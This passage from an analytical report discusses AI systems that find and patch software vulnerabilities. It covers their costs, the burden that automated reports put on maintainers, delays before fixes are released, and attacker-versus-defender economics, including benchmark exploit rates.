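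That cost per flaw is far below the final's, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. Nobody knows how many flaws the eight projects contained, so the system's success rate is unknown, and it had more time for each project than in the final. The result still shows that a volunteer project with one good computer could use much of the winning system, which had been uncertain because DARPA's budgets were generous.

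The framework can also run several systems together and let them share inputs, proofs and patches. Chin and colleagues showed that this exchange works but have not yet measured whether a combination finds more than a single system does.

### From a finished patch to an installed one

When Chin and colleagues published their results, maintainers had fixed three of the ten flaws and confirmed a fourth. They had not yet responded to the other six reports. The team had checked every patch by hand before sending it.

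Neither competition required systems to persuade a maintainer to accept their patches. The real flaws found during the 2025 final did have to go through the usual process. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* noted that maintainers had independently found and fixed one of them in the meantime.

Maintainers are often short of time, and automated reports can take up more of it. Chin and colleagues write that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shut down its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google was sending them valid reports without patches.

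Supplying a patch helps, but someone still has to review it, because by Team Atlanta's figures two to four of every ten patches that pass the automatic tests are wrong. The queries that produced a correct patch in PatchBench cost $6, and a one-hour review at $100 an hour would cost more than 16 times as much.

Reviews and releases also take time. Shen and colleagues cite a finding by Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021. The systems in the 2025 final needed an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch. The 2021 figure predates today's coding agents, and some of those days went into writing the fix, but writing patches faster does little to shorten the wait before someone reads the report.

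The computing power needed to find new flaws grows exponentially, which gives an advantage to a defender who searches first, but a long delay before the fix undermines it. During the delay, an attacker can find the same flaw again instead of one the defender missed, and the computing power needed for that grows only in proportion to the speed required. If a defender's 100 machines found a flaw in one day, an attacker with two machines could expect to find it in about 50 days, just inside the 52-day average delay.

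After a maintainer releases a fix, users remain exposed until they install it, and by then the flaw may be public. In BountyBench, the custom agent with Claude 3.7 succeeded on 5% of the detection tasks, but it exploited 67.5% of the flaws when given the full bounty report. A published report gives attackers the same kind of help against users who have not updated.
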